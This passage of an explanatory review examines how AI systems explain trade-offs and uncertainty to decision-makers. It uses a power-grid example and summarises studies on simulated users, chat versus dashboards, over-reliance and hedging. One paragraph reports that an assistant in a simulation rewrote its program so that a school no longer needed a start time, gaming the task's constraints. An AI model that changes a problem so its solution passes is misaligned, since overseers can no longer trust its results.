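- how much of that people do not already achieve without it
- how much the explanation improves people's decisions in practice

Suppose half of all operators put the cost of an overload at €500,000 and half at €900,000, and that all of them accept B unless they hear about the break-even point. The explanation changes nothing for the first half. Each operator in the second half could save €7,000 in expected cost by switching to A, so if they all switched, the explanation would save an average of €3,500 per decision across all operators. If only two in five of them switched, it would save €1,400. If some would have refused B anyway because they know about the hospital on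 the line, those decisions should not be credited to the explanation.

A good decision doesn't prove that the operator understood the trade-off. An operator who estimates the cost at €500,000 and clicks "accept" without reading anything chooses just as well as one who has checked every figure. Researchers could tell them apart only by changing the figures so that B, the recommended option, was no longer the right choice.

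### Simulated decision-makers

Conversations are expensive to test on people, so some researchers use language models to play the decision-makers. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin simulated parents, principals and other people with a stake in school start times in San Francisco. An AI assistant had to help each of them choose among three start times for each of 10 schools, which allows 59,049 schedules. Every simulated person had a hidden utility function, a formula that scores any schedule according to what that person wants:

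U = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + w₃ × f₃

Here f₁ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on when the person's own school starts. The term f₂ is 1 if the schedule avoids having too many students start at the same time, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, f₃ is 1 if changes from the current schedule are kept small, and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1 and differ from person to person.

The researchers wrote 109 such functions. They combined each one with two ways of speaking, vague and precise, and two kinds of feedback about proposed schedules, which produced 436 simulated decision-makers. These were meant to talk like real people, so a parent would complain about early drop-offs instead of quoting a weight.

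With GPT-4.1 playing both sides, 65.1% of the conversations reached the best schedule for the person. That fell to 16.7% when the simulated person could send only one message and receive one reply, and to only 26.3% when the simulated person was also told to share everything they could in that message. Precise speakers reached the best schedule in 73.4% of conversations, compared with 56.9% for vague speakers.

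The results suggest that conversation helps an assistant find out what people want, but the researchers' measure of success also favoured longer conversations. The simulated people learned from a tool whether a schedule was the best they could get, which no operator would know. The researchers also counted the best schedule that came up at any point, and conversations averaged six or seven turns, so they allowed more attempts than a single exchange did.

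The experiment measured the quality of the decision, not human understanding. No people took part, and nobody asked the simulated principals what other schools would lose under their preferred schedule or what would make a different one better. They could reach the best schedule just by objecting to each proposal until the tool approved one.

One conversation shows how little operators might understand about the trade-offs. An assistant that could write its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant changed the program so that one school no longer needed a start time. A human principal might have objected, so the example also raises doubts about how well the simulation represents people.

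Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real ones in online retail tasks, such as changing or returning an order. GPT-4o played the assistant, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which language model played the customer. On tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, participants in the United States succeeded only 39% of the time. On tasks where simulated customers had failed all five attempts, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, though some improvement was likely by chance, since tasks chosen for five straight failures will often go better on another try. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found that simulated shoppers completed tasks about as well as people but chose different products. For a study of trade-offs, that difference in choices matters more than the similar completion rates.

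The user study in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) checks a simulated traveller's choices by giving people the same ones. Participants read a short profile of a traveller and choose between two travel plans, one of which gives up something the traveller asked for. In three of the six scenarios, that plan offers something the traveller values in return. In the other three, the decoys, it improves something the profile doesn't mention. The simulated traveller accepts every worthwhile exchange and rejects every decoy, so the researchers can see whether people do the same. Decoys would also be useful in a test for operators, because someone who has learned only that the system makes trade-offs might accept any exchange that sounds reasonable.

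### A comprehension test for the grid example

A test for the grid example could combine several of these ideas. The operator first questions the system about plans A and B for as long as they like. The researchers then remove the assistant and its answers, as Xuan and colleagues did, but leave the operator a calculator, the price and risk of each plan, and the system's assumed cost of an overload, €500,000. The test questions cover only the choice between the two plans, whereas tests of situation awareness cover what is happening on the grid. The operator can always answer "cannot tell".

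| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What do you gain and lose by choosing B instead of A? | You save €38,000, and the risk rises from 1% to 6%. | The operator has noticed only the price. |
| 2. How many overloads would you expect in 100 such afternoons? | About one with A and six with B | "Slightly more risk" has stuck, but not how much more. |
| 3. If an overload costs €900,000, which option is better? | A, at €49,000 against €56,000 | The operator treats the recommendation as right for everyone. |
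| 4. If an overload costs €600,000, which option is better? | B, at €38,000 against €46,000 | The operator thinks any increase favours A. |
| 5. If an overload costs €700,000 and B's risk is 7%, which option is better? | A, at €47,000 against €51,000 | The operator has memorised the break-even points but not the assumption behind them. |
| 6. If only A's price changes, to €30,000, what will the system recommend? | B, at €32,000 against €35,000 | The operator cannot predict the system. |
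| 7. Is there another option with a risk below 5% for less than €30,000? | Cannot tell | The operator assumes that A and B are the only options. |
| 8. How far off could the 6% be if the wind picks up? | Cannot tell | The operator is inventing a margin of error. |

An operator who always answers "B" gets only questions 4 and 6 right, and one who always answers "cannot tell" gets only 7 and 8. Researchers should report each answer separately, because two operators who each get six right may have different gaps. Someone who misses questions 7 and 8 understands the calculation but trusts it too much, while someone who misses 3 and 5 may approve a plan that is wrong for the line.

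The test should also include the question "What do you think an overload on this line would cost, and which option would you choose?" Given the system's figures for price and risk, an operator who answers more than €760,000 should choose A, and one who answers less should choose B. The researchers would need to ask for reasons before marking a mismatch as an error, because an operator who says €600,000 and chooses A may have misunderstood, or may know that the crew needed for B is busy tomorrow.

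Operators could rate their understanding before and after the test, and estimate how likely each of their answers is to be right. To find out what the conversation contributed, the researchers would give a second group a table with the same options and break-even points, and the same amount of time to study it. Both groups should retake the test an hour later with new figures, because an operator who studies a plan in the morning may not have to act on it until the afternoon.

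## Whether conversation teaches operators more than a dashboard or fixed text

An operator could learn the €760,000 figure from a chatbot, a slider on a dashboard or a sentence in a fixed template. To test whether the form matters, researchers have to give every group the same calculations and vary only how people access them. Otherwise a chatbot may do better because it supplied more information, as may have happened in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues.

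Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to a fair comparison. People tended to find conversation easier or more helpful, but they did not consistently make better decisions with it. In one study, participants were much more likely to abandon a correct judgement when a language model explained the AI's advice.

### Standing by a correct judgement

He and colleagues recruited 306 people online, most of them without a background in machine learning, to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone. They then saw the advice of an AI, which was right about seven applicants and wrong about three, and could change their minds. There were five groups, which differed in the help they got with understanding the advice:

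- no explanation
- a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, one per tab
- a chat with the same five kinds of explanation, in which people chose questions from buttons and menus
- an "evaluative" version of this chat, which also compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own
- a chat run by GPT-4, which accepted any typed question, used the same five methods and explained the results in its own words

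There were only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. This allowed He and colleagues to calculate two measures of reliance:

correct switching = times the person switched to the AI / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

correct self-reliance = times the person kept their answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

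Neither measure is enough by itself, because someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. In the grid example, suppose high winds have raised B's true risk from 6% to 10%. B's expected cost is then €52,000, so A is better at €45,000, but the system still recommends B. An operator who had chosen A because of the wind shows correct self-reliance by keeping that choice.

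| Help with the AI's advice | Correct switching | Correct self-reliance | Correct final decisions | Average time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with buttons and menus | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Evaluative chat | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

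Every kind of explanation made people more likely to change their minds. Participants who disagreed with the AI at first switched 31% of the time without an explanation and 57% or 58% of the time with one. Some of these switches were improvements, but correct switches rose by a statistically significant amount only for the chat with buttons and menus. Participants who had rightly disagreed with the AI were significantly less likely to keep their answer in all four groups that got explanations. They kept it more than half the time without an explanation, but only about one time in nine when GPT-4 explained the advice.

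The good and bad switches roughly cancelled out. The differences in final accuracy were not significant, and every group did worse than the AI would have done alone.

Whether an explanation improves decisions therefore depends on who tends to be right when the person and the AI disagree. Compared with no explanation, GPT-4 added about 13 correct decisions for every 100 cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right, and lost about 46 for every 100 cases in which the reverse was true. It would do more good than harm only if cases of the first kind were at least 3.5 times as common as cases of the second. That threshold is about 1.9 for the dashboard and 1.4 for the chat with buttons and menus. A grid company might accept GPT-4's ratio if its software were nearly always right, but operators review recommendations mainly to catch the software's mistakes.

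These figures are rough because the AI was wrong about only three applicants, so each person's self-reliance score depends on three decisions at most. He and colleagues also recruited the GPT-4 group later, as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so this group may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The drop from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard is therefore better supported than the further drop to 0.11 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower than the dashboard group but did not differ significantly from the group that used the chat with buttons and menus.

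*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 57 people who checked alerts about attacks on drones. However, its means and standard deviations for agreement, switching and both reliance measures, and all five of its test statistics, match those of He and colleagues to the second decimal, even though the task and sample were different. The study therefore does not count as an independent replication.

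### What people learned about the AI

He and colleagues' results give little support to the claim in their abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chats without a language model. On the objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than all three of those groups.

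For the objective measure, participants named the three details of an application, such as income or credit history, that had most influenced their own decision. He and colleagues scored each one by its place in the AI's ranking of all 11 details, from 11 points for first place down to 1 for last.

This shows whether people decided for the same reasons as the AI, which is not quite the same as knowing its reasons. A loan officer who knew that the AI gave too much weight to income, and so looked mainly at credit history, would get a low score despite understanding the AI well. Participants with higher scores made more correct decisions overall (a correlation of 0.33), but they also agreed with the AI more often (0.47) and were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong (−0.30). Similarly, an operator who has adopted the software's €500,000 as their own estimate will find its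 recommendations easy to follow, including the ones that are wrong for a line that supplies a hospital.

The feeling of understanding was even less useful. People who thought the explanations helped them understand which details mattered were also less likely to keep a right answer (−0.29), and they did not make correct decisions more often than others (0.05).

It is unclear why the GPT-4 group scored worst. They asked to see the AI's ranking more often than people in the other two chats, so they had many chances to learn it. The ranking may have been harder to pick out of several paragraphs than from a bar chart. GPT-4 may also have misreported it, as another language model did with a flipped chart in the study by Feustel and colleagues. The cause may instead be the illusion of explanatory depth, as He and colleagues suspect, but they inferred this from the pattern of results and did not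 test it directly.

A chatbot, unlike a dashboard, invites operators to ask for its opinion. The 61 participants in this group sent 1,946 messages, about 40% of which came from five suggested questions. In some of the other messages, participants asked what the chatbot thought, for example "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" An operator who asks a chatbot whether B is really the best option may get an answer that sounds like a second opinion but only restates the original recommendation.

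### Similar plans but better ratings

The loan study compared conversation mainly with a dashboard, while Fouilhé and colleagues compared it with fixed text. Their 131 lay participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 goals was worth a number of points, and the best possible plan scored 27. In one group, 66 people used the language layer built on GPT-4.1-mini. The other 65 chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates. Both versions showed answers in a chat window, so the comparison tests what the language model added rather than the effect of a chat format. Neither version had access to the points, so neither could simply recommend the best plan.

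The language-model group scored 20.8 on average and the template group 20.5. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to 1.8 points for the difference, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second found a plan worth 27 points. Both groups took about 14 minutes.

Yet the language-model group rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task less difficult. If Fouilhé and colleagues had collected only ratings, the language model would have looked like a clear success.

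The language-model group also got more information, even though they asked half as many questions (an average of 11.4 each, compared with 22.8). A single broad question could trigger many calculations, so their questions produced an average of 41.7 queries to the underlying program, nearly twice as many as in the other group. This may be an advantage, because people got equally good plans with fewer questions, but the extra information in a more flexible form did not lead to noticeably better plans.

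This may be because of what they asked. The program often suggested the question "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?", and many people clicked it. The answer shows which goals they could add without giving up any current ones, but not what they could gain by giving one up. In the grid example, an operator who keeps asking whether B can be made safer at no extra cost will keep hearing that it can't, and will never learn that spending €38,000 more would make it safer by five percentage points.

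Nobody tested what the participants had understood, so one group may still have understood the conflicts better than the other.

### Why asking more and scoring higher go together

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33). The correlation in the template group was not significant (−0.16). Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversational explanations build on each other, unlike templates.

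The correlation doesn't show that asking questions improved the plans, because the researchers did not assign people to ask many or few questions. Participants who were keen on the task, or good at it, may have both asked more and planned better. Someone who tries more plans also has more occasions to ask questions and more chances to get a high score. When Fouilhé and colleagues divided the number of questions by the number of plans tried, the correlation fell to 0.25 but was still significant.

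The averages are also hard to reconcile with a purely causal explanation. In the published figures, each extra question was associated with about 0.24 more points. If asking had caused the whole difference, someone who asked nothing would have scored about 18, well below the template group's average of 20.5. The language model would then have lowered scores for users who asked few questions by about as much as it raised them for users who asked many. This is possible, since a fixed list of questions may help people who don't know what to ask, but differences in motivation could explain the same pattern.

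Motivation could also explain why the template group showed no such correlation. Typing a question takes some thought but clicking through a list does not, so the number of clicks may be a poor measure of engagement. The number of questions also varied widely in that group, with a standard deviation of 19.6, and a few people who clicked on everything could have distorted the result. A standard test for the difference between the two groups' correlations gives a p-value of about 0.005, or about 0.07 with rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme cases.

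An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to ask either at least 15 questions or no more than five. If the first group made better plans than the second with the language model but not with the templates, Fouilhé and colleagues would be right.

### Easy and hard questions about factory data

Managers do much of their work with dashboards, so they are a tougher test for a chatbot than people who have never used a dashboard. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recruited 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. About half used a dashboard and the rest used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, both with the same simulated factory data. Each manager completed three increasingly difficult tasks. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more pieces of information.

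| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Across all three tasks, accuracy was 75.6% with the chatbot and 73.0% with the dashboard, not a significant difference. Participants were clearly faster with the chatbot on the easiest task but not on the others. They may also have been more accurate with it on that task, but the paper is inconsistent about this. The confidence interval in the results excludes zero, while the discussion describes the difference as not significant.

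The managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding, but this advantage was also largest on the easiest task. Figliè and colleagues suggest that one question can replace a search through several screens. They also suggest that harder tasks require people to compare many figures, which stay visible on a dashboard but scroll out of view in a chat. An operator using a chat to compare ten plans by price, risk and complexity would probably have the same difficulty.

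But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the chatbot's advantage may instead have shrunk because the dashboard users had learned where everything was by the third task. If so, an operator who uses the same dashboard every day would gain little from a chatbot, even on easy questions.

The same team had already run a smaller study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 people, mostly computer-science students, completed two tasks with a chatbot and two with a commercial factory dashboard. Twelve rated the chatbot more useful, and two rated the dashboard more useful. The chatbot led to clearly better answers on only one of the four tasks, choosing the cutting machine that would save the most by powering down automatically when idle.

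One participant praised the chatbot because "you don't even need to think about it". This helps someone who needs one number quickly, but it may hinder learning about a trade-off, because people who compare the options themselves probably remember more of the comparison than people who only receive the result.

The participants seemed aware of the chatbot's limits. Fifteen said they would use the chatbot when speed mattered, and three said they would use the dashboard. When they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard, two chose both, and none chose the chatbot alone. Some participants repeated a question to see whether the chatbot would give the same answer, which used up some of the time they had saved.

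Participants in both studies had to find out from data which machine or day met a criterion, and no software recommended an answer that they could accept or reject. The results are relevant to an operator who wants to know how often a line was overloaded last month, but they cannot show whether a chatbot makes operators more likely to approve a wrong recommendation.

### What an explanation contains

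Differences between chat, text and charts may matter less than what an explanation contains. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and another saw how much each feature of the house contributed to the AI's estimate. The other two groups got counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would lead the AI to a different result. One of these groups saw a single example of such a change, and the other saw a range.

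For the grid, a single example might be "A would be better if an overload cost €900,000." A range would be "A would be better if an overload cost anything above €760,000." Someone who has read only the single example can't tell whether A would be better at €800,000.

While participants could see the explanations, only those given ranges estimated prices significantly better than those given no explanation. Röber and colleagues had also randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of displaying the explanations, and the result held when they took the display into account. This does not show whether one display worked better than another. The evidence for ranges is also modest, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly.

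Participants then estimated the prices of further houses without seeing the AI's estimate or an explanation, and guessed what the AI would predict. None of the groups that had received explanations did significantly better than the group that had not. The ranges seem to have helped people use the AI's estimates but did not teach them how the AI produced those estimates.

The explanations may also have worked partly by persuasion. When participants could choose between their own estimate and the AI's, those who had seen ranges chose the AI's significantly more often than the control group did, as long as they had full information about the house. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own estimates, so trusting the AI more was a good strategy in this study. If the AI had been less accurate than the participants, the same explanation might have made their estimates worse.

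### The case for conversation

Supporters of conversation can reasonably reply that He and colleagues' results count against explanations in general more than against conversation, since the dashboard alone cut correct self-reliance by half. The group that chatted through buttons and menus had the highest rate of correct switching and the most correct decisions of the five groups, though its lead over the dashboard was small and not statistically significant. According to He and colleagues, most participants in Slack and colleagues' evaluation of TalkToModel also preferred it and performed better with it. A chat that only selects and displays calculations may be at least as good as a dashboard, and the extra risk may come from letting a language model write the case for the AI's recommendation.

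Another reply is that these studies gave dialogue little chance to help. In the study by He and colleagues, participants judged loans for strangers and earned an extra five pence for each correct decision. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, half of the conversations ended after a single question and answer. These participants lacked the reasons operators have to ask follow-up questions, such as a hospital on the line or a crew that is busy tomorrow. The researchers also knew in advance what information mattered for the tasks, but a conversation may be most useful when the operator mentions something that nobody thought to put on the dashboard.

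The language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, are also old by the standards of late 2026 and made mistakes that current models would avoid. A current model might be better at noticing that an operator has misunderstood something. But it could also be more persuasive, so it is hard to guess whether it would make people more or less likely to keep a correct judgement. Accuracy on standard benchmarks does not measure this.

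Conversation may also help some people more than others. In the larger factory study, Figliè and colleagues found that accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the chatbot among managers who rated their own data skills as low, with no reliable difference among the other managers. This result needs confirmation, because the comparison they had planned in advance, between managers with high and low skills, was not significant. It would fit the argument that people who can already find and read the right chart have little need for a chatbot.

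People can retain what they learn from a chatbot after the conversation ends. Xuan and colleagues found gains when they tested participants without the chatbot. A fixed text with the same warnings and extra explanation might have taught them just as much, but nobody has shown that it would.

The obvious compromise for a control room is to offer both conversation and a dashboard. Several students in the smaller factory study wanted this, and Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with charts that people can inspect. An operator could ask what would make A the better choice and see the answer as a sentence next to a slider already set to €760,000. They could then check the answer themselves by moving the slider to €900,000 and watching the two expected costs change.

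### An experiment that would separate form from content

A better experiment would give all participants the same grid cases and the same figures, including the break-even points. One group would read the figures in a fixed text, and another would use a table with sliders. A third would ask questions in a chat that displayed only calculated results, and a fourth would use a current language model that answered in its own words. A fifth would see the recommendation without an explanation.

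Everyone would choose an option before seeing the recommendation, so the researchers could measure both kinds of reliance. The system should be wrong often enough to measure correct self-reliance, and for reasons an attentive operator could discover, such as a forecast that ignores high winds. Afterwards, everyone would take a comprehension test without access to the explanations.

The researchers would also have to decide how to account for time. In the loan study, the GPT-4 group spent almost twice as long as the dashboard group, so if they had learned more, the extra time might have been the reason. The researchers could give every group ten minutes per case to see which form teaches more, or let people stop when they liked and compare how much they had learned per minute to see which form is more practical in a control room.

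The experiment would need about 67 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in correct self-reliance as large as the one between the dashboard and GPT-4, and about 250 to detect a difference of 0.1. Fouilhé and colleagues would have needed about 300 people per group, instead of 66, to have the same chance of detecting a difference of one point. Few grid companies have that many operators, but researchers could use fewer if each operator judged many more cases in which the system was wrong.

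If the two chat groups scored higher on the comprehension test than the text and table groups, and kept their correct judgements at least as often, conversation would have taught them something the other forms did not. If only the group with the free-form language model felt better informed, but it scored no higher on the test, the model's answers would have persuaded operators without teaching them more. If all four groups with explanations did equally well, a grid company could reasonably choose whichever form its operators find quickest to use.

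## Whether words can convey uncertainty

An operator who reads that option B carries a 6% risk of an overload may wonder whether the line will actually overload, whether 6% is the right estimate, and whether the language layer has reported the software's figure correctly. Each of these doubts could change the choice between B and the safer option A:

- **The outcome.** Even if 6% is exactly right, B costs €2,000 on about 94 afternoons in a hundred and €502,000 on the other six. Its average of €32,000 is lower than A's €45,000, but a company that could not cope with another overload this year might still pay for A.
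- **The estimate.** Suppose the wind forecast is unsettled and B's true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The average is still 6%, so an operator who has to decide now should choose B. But if a new forecast tomorrow morning will settle the matter, and A will still be available at the same price, it pays to wait. The operator could then keep B if the risk is 2%, at an expected cost of €12,000, and switch to A if it is 10%. That averages €28,500, which is €3,500 less than choosing B today.
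- **The answer.** The software may have calculated 16% and the reply may have dropped the first digit. B's expected cost is then €82,000, and A is much better.

Researchers call the first of these aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, as Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. The third arises only when the calculation reaches the reader through an intermediary.

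"I'm fairly sure B will be fine" could express uncertainty about the outcome, the estimate or the answer itself. It therefore doesn't tell the operator whether to put a crew on standby in case of a bad outcome, wait for a new forecast to improve the estimate, or look at the solver's output to check the answer.

### How people read "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities in its reports. For example, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends. In the study, 223 people from a university community read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and said what probability they thought the IPCC meant in each. Some saw only the words, some could also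 open a table of definitions, and the others saw a range of numbers next to each term.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely" when the text gave no numbers. The IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little, and 52% of the people who could open it still gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%. Numbers in the text reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

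Some of the sentences were awkward, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Such double negatives could explain some of the errors, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

A later study in 24 countries produced similar results. According to Fordham University, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and adding numbers doubled how often people read the most extreme terms correctly. Even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may have let their own views of the events influence their answers. Similarly, an operator who reads "6%" and says "more like 10%" may understand the forecast but disagree with it.

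In the grid example, words alone would hide the trade-off, because the IPCC's definition of "very unlikely" covers both A's 1% and B's 6% chance of an overload. An operator who reads that an overload is very unlikely under either option will probably assign both the same probability, whether that is 5% or 33%. B then looks €38,000 cheaper however much an overload would cost, so even an operator worried about a hospital on the line would have no reason to pay for A.

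The IPCC, however, chose to express uncertainty in words partly because a single number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Many people also struggle with numbers, though grid engineers are unlikely to. *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* (Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, 2016) cites a German and American study in which about 30% of participants could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the biggest risk.

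A numerical range can show how precise an estimate is. Budescu and colleagues gave some participants the IPCC's wide ranges and others narrower ones. Those who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, for example 12 percentage points wide instead of 20 for "very unlikely". They had evidently taken the width as a sign of precision. An operator who read "very unlikely (2% to 10%)" would therefore learn how precise the estimate is as well as how likely the outcome is, and might decide to wait for the morning's forecast. Budescu and colleagues also recommend stating where the uncertainty comes from and whether further research could reduce it.

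### What language models mean by the same words

A language layer may have to turn 6% into words, or turn an operator's "unlikely" into a number for the solver. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on 11 expressions of likelihood. They compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

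The models put the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Some people put that word near zero and others near 50%. The models' averages are close enough to people's that disagreement between operators about what a word means is probably still the larger problem.

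Agreement about isolated words doesn't guarantee that a model uses them well in its answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that human interpretations of such expressions only partly captured how models used them to describe their own uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models were less likely to explain probabilities if the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. This matters because an operator who is worried about the hospital needs the 6% figure more than most.

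### Weather forecasts in text and graphics

Gkatzia and colleagues tested whether text helps people act on uncertain forecasts. In their online game, players sent an ice-cream vendor to one of two places, using forecasts of rain and temperature for four weeks. They also stated how confident they were in each choice. The game then drew the weather at random from the forecast probabilities, and players won or lost money depending on their choice and confidence.

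The researchers recruited 442 adults through social media. Some saw only graphics, some only text, and some both. Two rule-based programs generated the text. One followed the World Meteorological Organization's guidelines and described a 30% chance of rain as "possible - less likely than not". The other imitated television forecasters and described the same forecast as "Mainly dry with sunny spells".

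| Forecast format | Average winnings | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics only | 81 | 78.5% |
| Text only | 101 | 66% |
| Graphics and text | 118 | 83.7% |

Players who saw both formats won about 45% more than those who saw only graphics, a statistically significant difference. Players who saw only text won about 25% more than those who saw only graphics, but Gkatzia and colleagues give no significance test for that comparison. The benefit came largely from women, who won 114 with text and 61 with graphics, while men did about equally well with every format. This difference needs confirmation because the 197 women were divided among five versions of the game.

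The winnings are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Confident players stood to lose more, so people who saw only text may have done better partly by betting more cautiously rather than by choosing better places for the vendor. The random weather also added luck.

Surprisingly, the text in the style of television forecasters did about as well as the more explicit one, even though it did not mention the chance of rain in this example. But rain gives an ice-cream vendor a bad week at most. A grid forecast worded as "mainly secure" would leave out the 6% chance of a €500,000 loss. The better lesson for a control room is probably that text and graphics work well together.

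### Readers' confidence in a model's answer

The weather study concerned uncertainty about outcomes, whereas Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied uncertainty about whether a language model's answer was correct. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. They then showed people the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

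The study had 301 participants, mostly without expertise in the subjects. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers used two measures:

- **Calibration error** is the gap between confidence and accuracy. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|, where nₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and N is the total. If people give 90% to a group of answers of which 60% are correct, that group's error is 30 percentage points.
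- **Discrimination** is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For all three models, people generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their calibration error was much larger than the model's. The models' internal confidence had discrimination scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

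The overestimate may be larger here than in ordinary use because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and participants couldn't have known the questions were so hard. But this doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since they could still have rated the doubtful answers lower than the rest.

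In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their confidence to match the phrase. They were also more confident after reading longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A grid operator may trust three paragraphs about B more than one sentence, even if both are based on the same 6%.

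Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrase always matched the model's internal confidence, using only the ratings from cases in which it happened to match. People's calibration and discrimination were better than with the usual explanations. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because recognising a doubtful answer doesn't help someone who can't find a better one. An operator who doubts a figure can look it up in the solver's output, so matched wording might be more useful in a control room.

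All three models are now old, but more recent work suggests that matching words to confidence is still difficult. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, meaning no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so an operator who trusted every unhedged answer would still accept many wrong ones. When a question left out something essential, the models stated an assumption or noted the gap in only 5.7% of the cases they tried to answer. An operator who asks "What's the risk?" without saying which option they mean is asking this kind of question.

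Asking the model how sure it is may not help much either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which models gave their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the figures should have totalled 100%. They totalled between 198% and 315% when the answer was presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it was presented as the user's. A designer who wants a model to check a reply might therefore do better to present it as someone else's.

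Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1-70B answer each training question several times. They estimated how likely each model was to be right from how often its answers agreed, then trained it to state that estimate. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The improvement was smaller in fields outside the training data, such as medicine and law, so a grid company would want to train and test on its own questions. The experiment had no human readers, so it did not test whether people would make better use of the more accurate figures.

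Even a well-trained model's confidence would apply only to its answer. If a language layer writes "I'm 95% sure that B's risk is 6%", the 95% may refer to its confidence that it copied the solver's figure correctly. An operator could easily read it as confidence in the weather forecast, about which the model may have no information.

### Explaining why the AI is unsure

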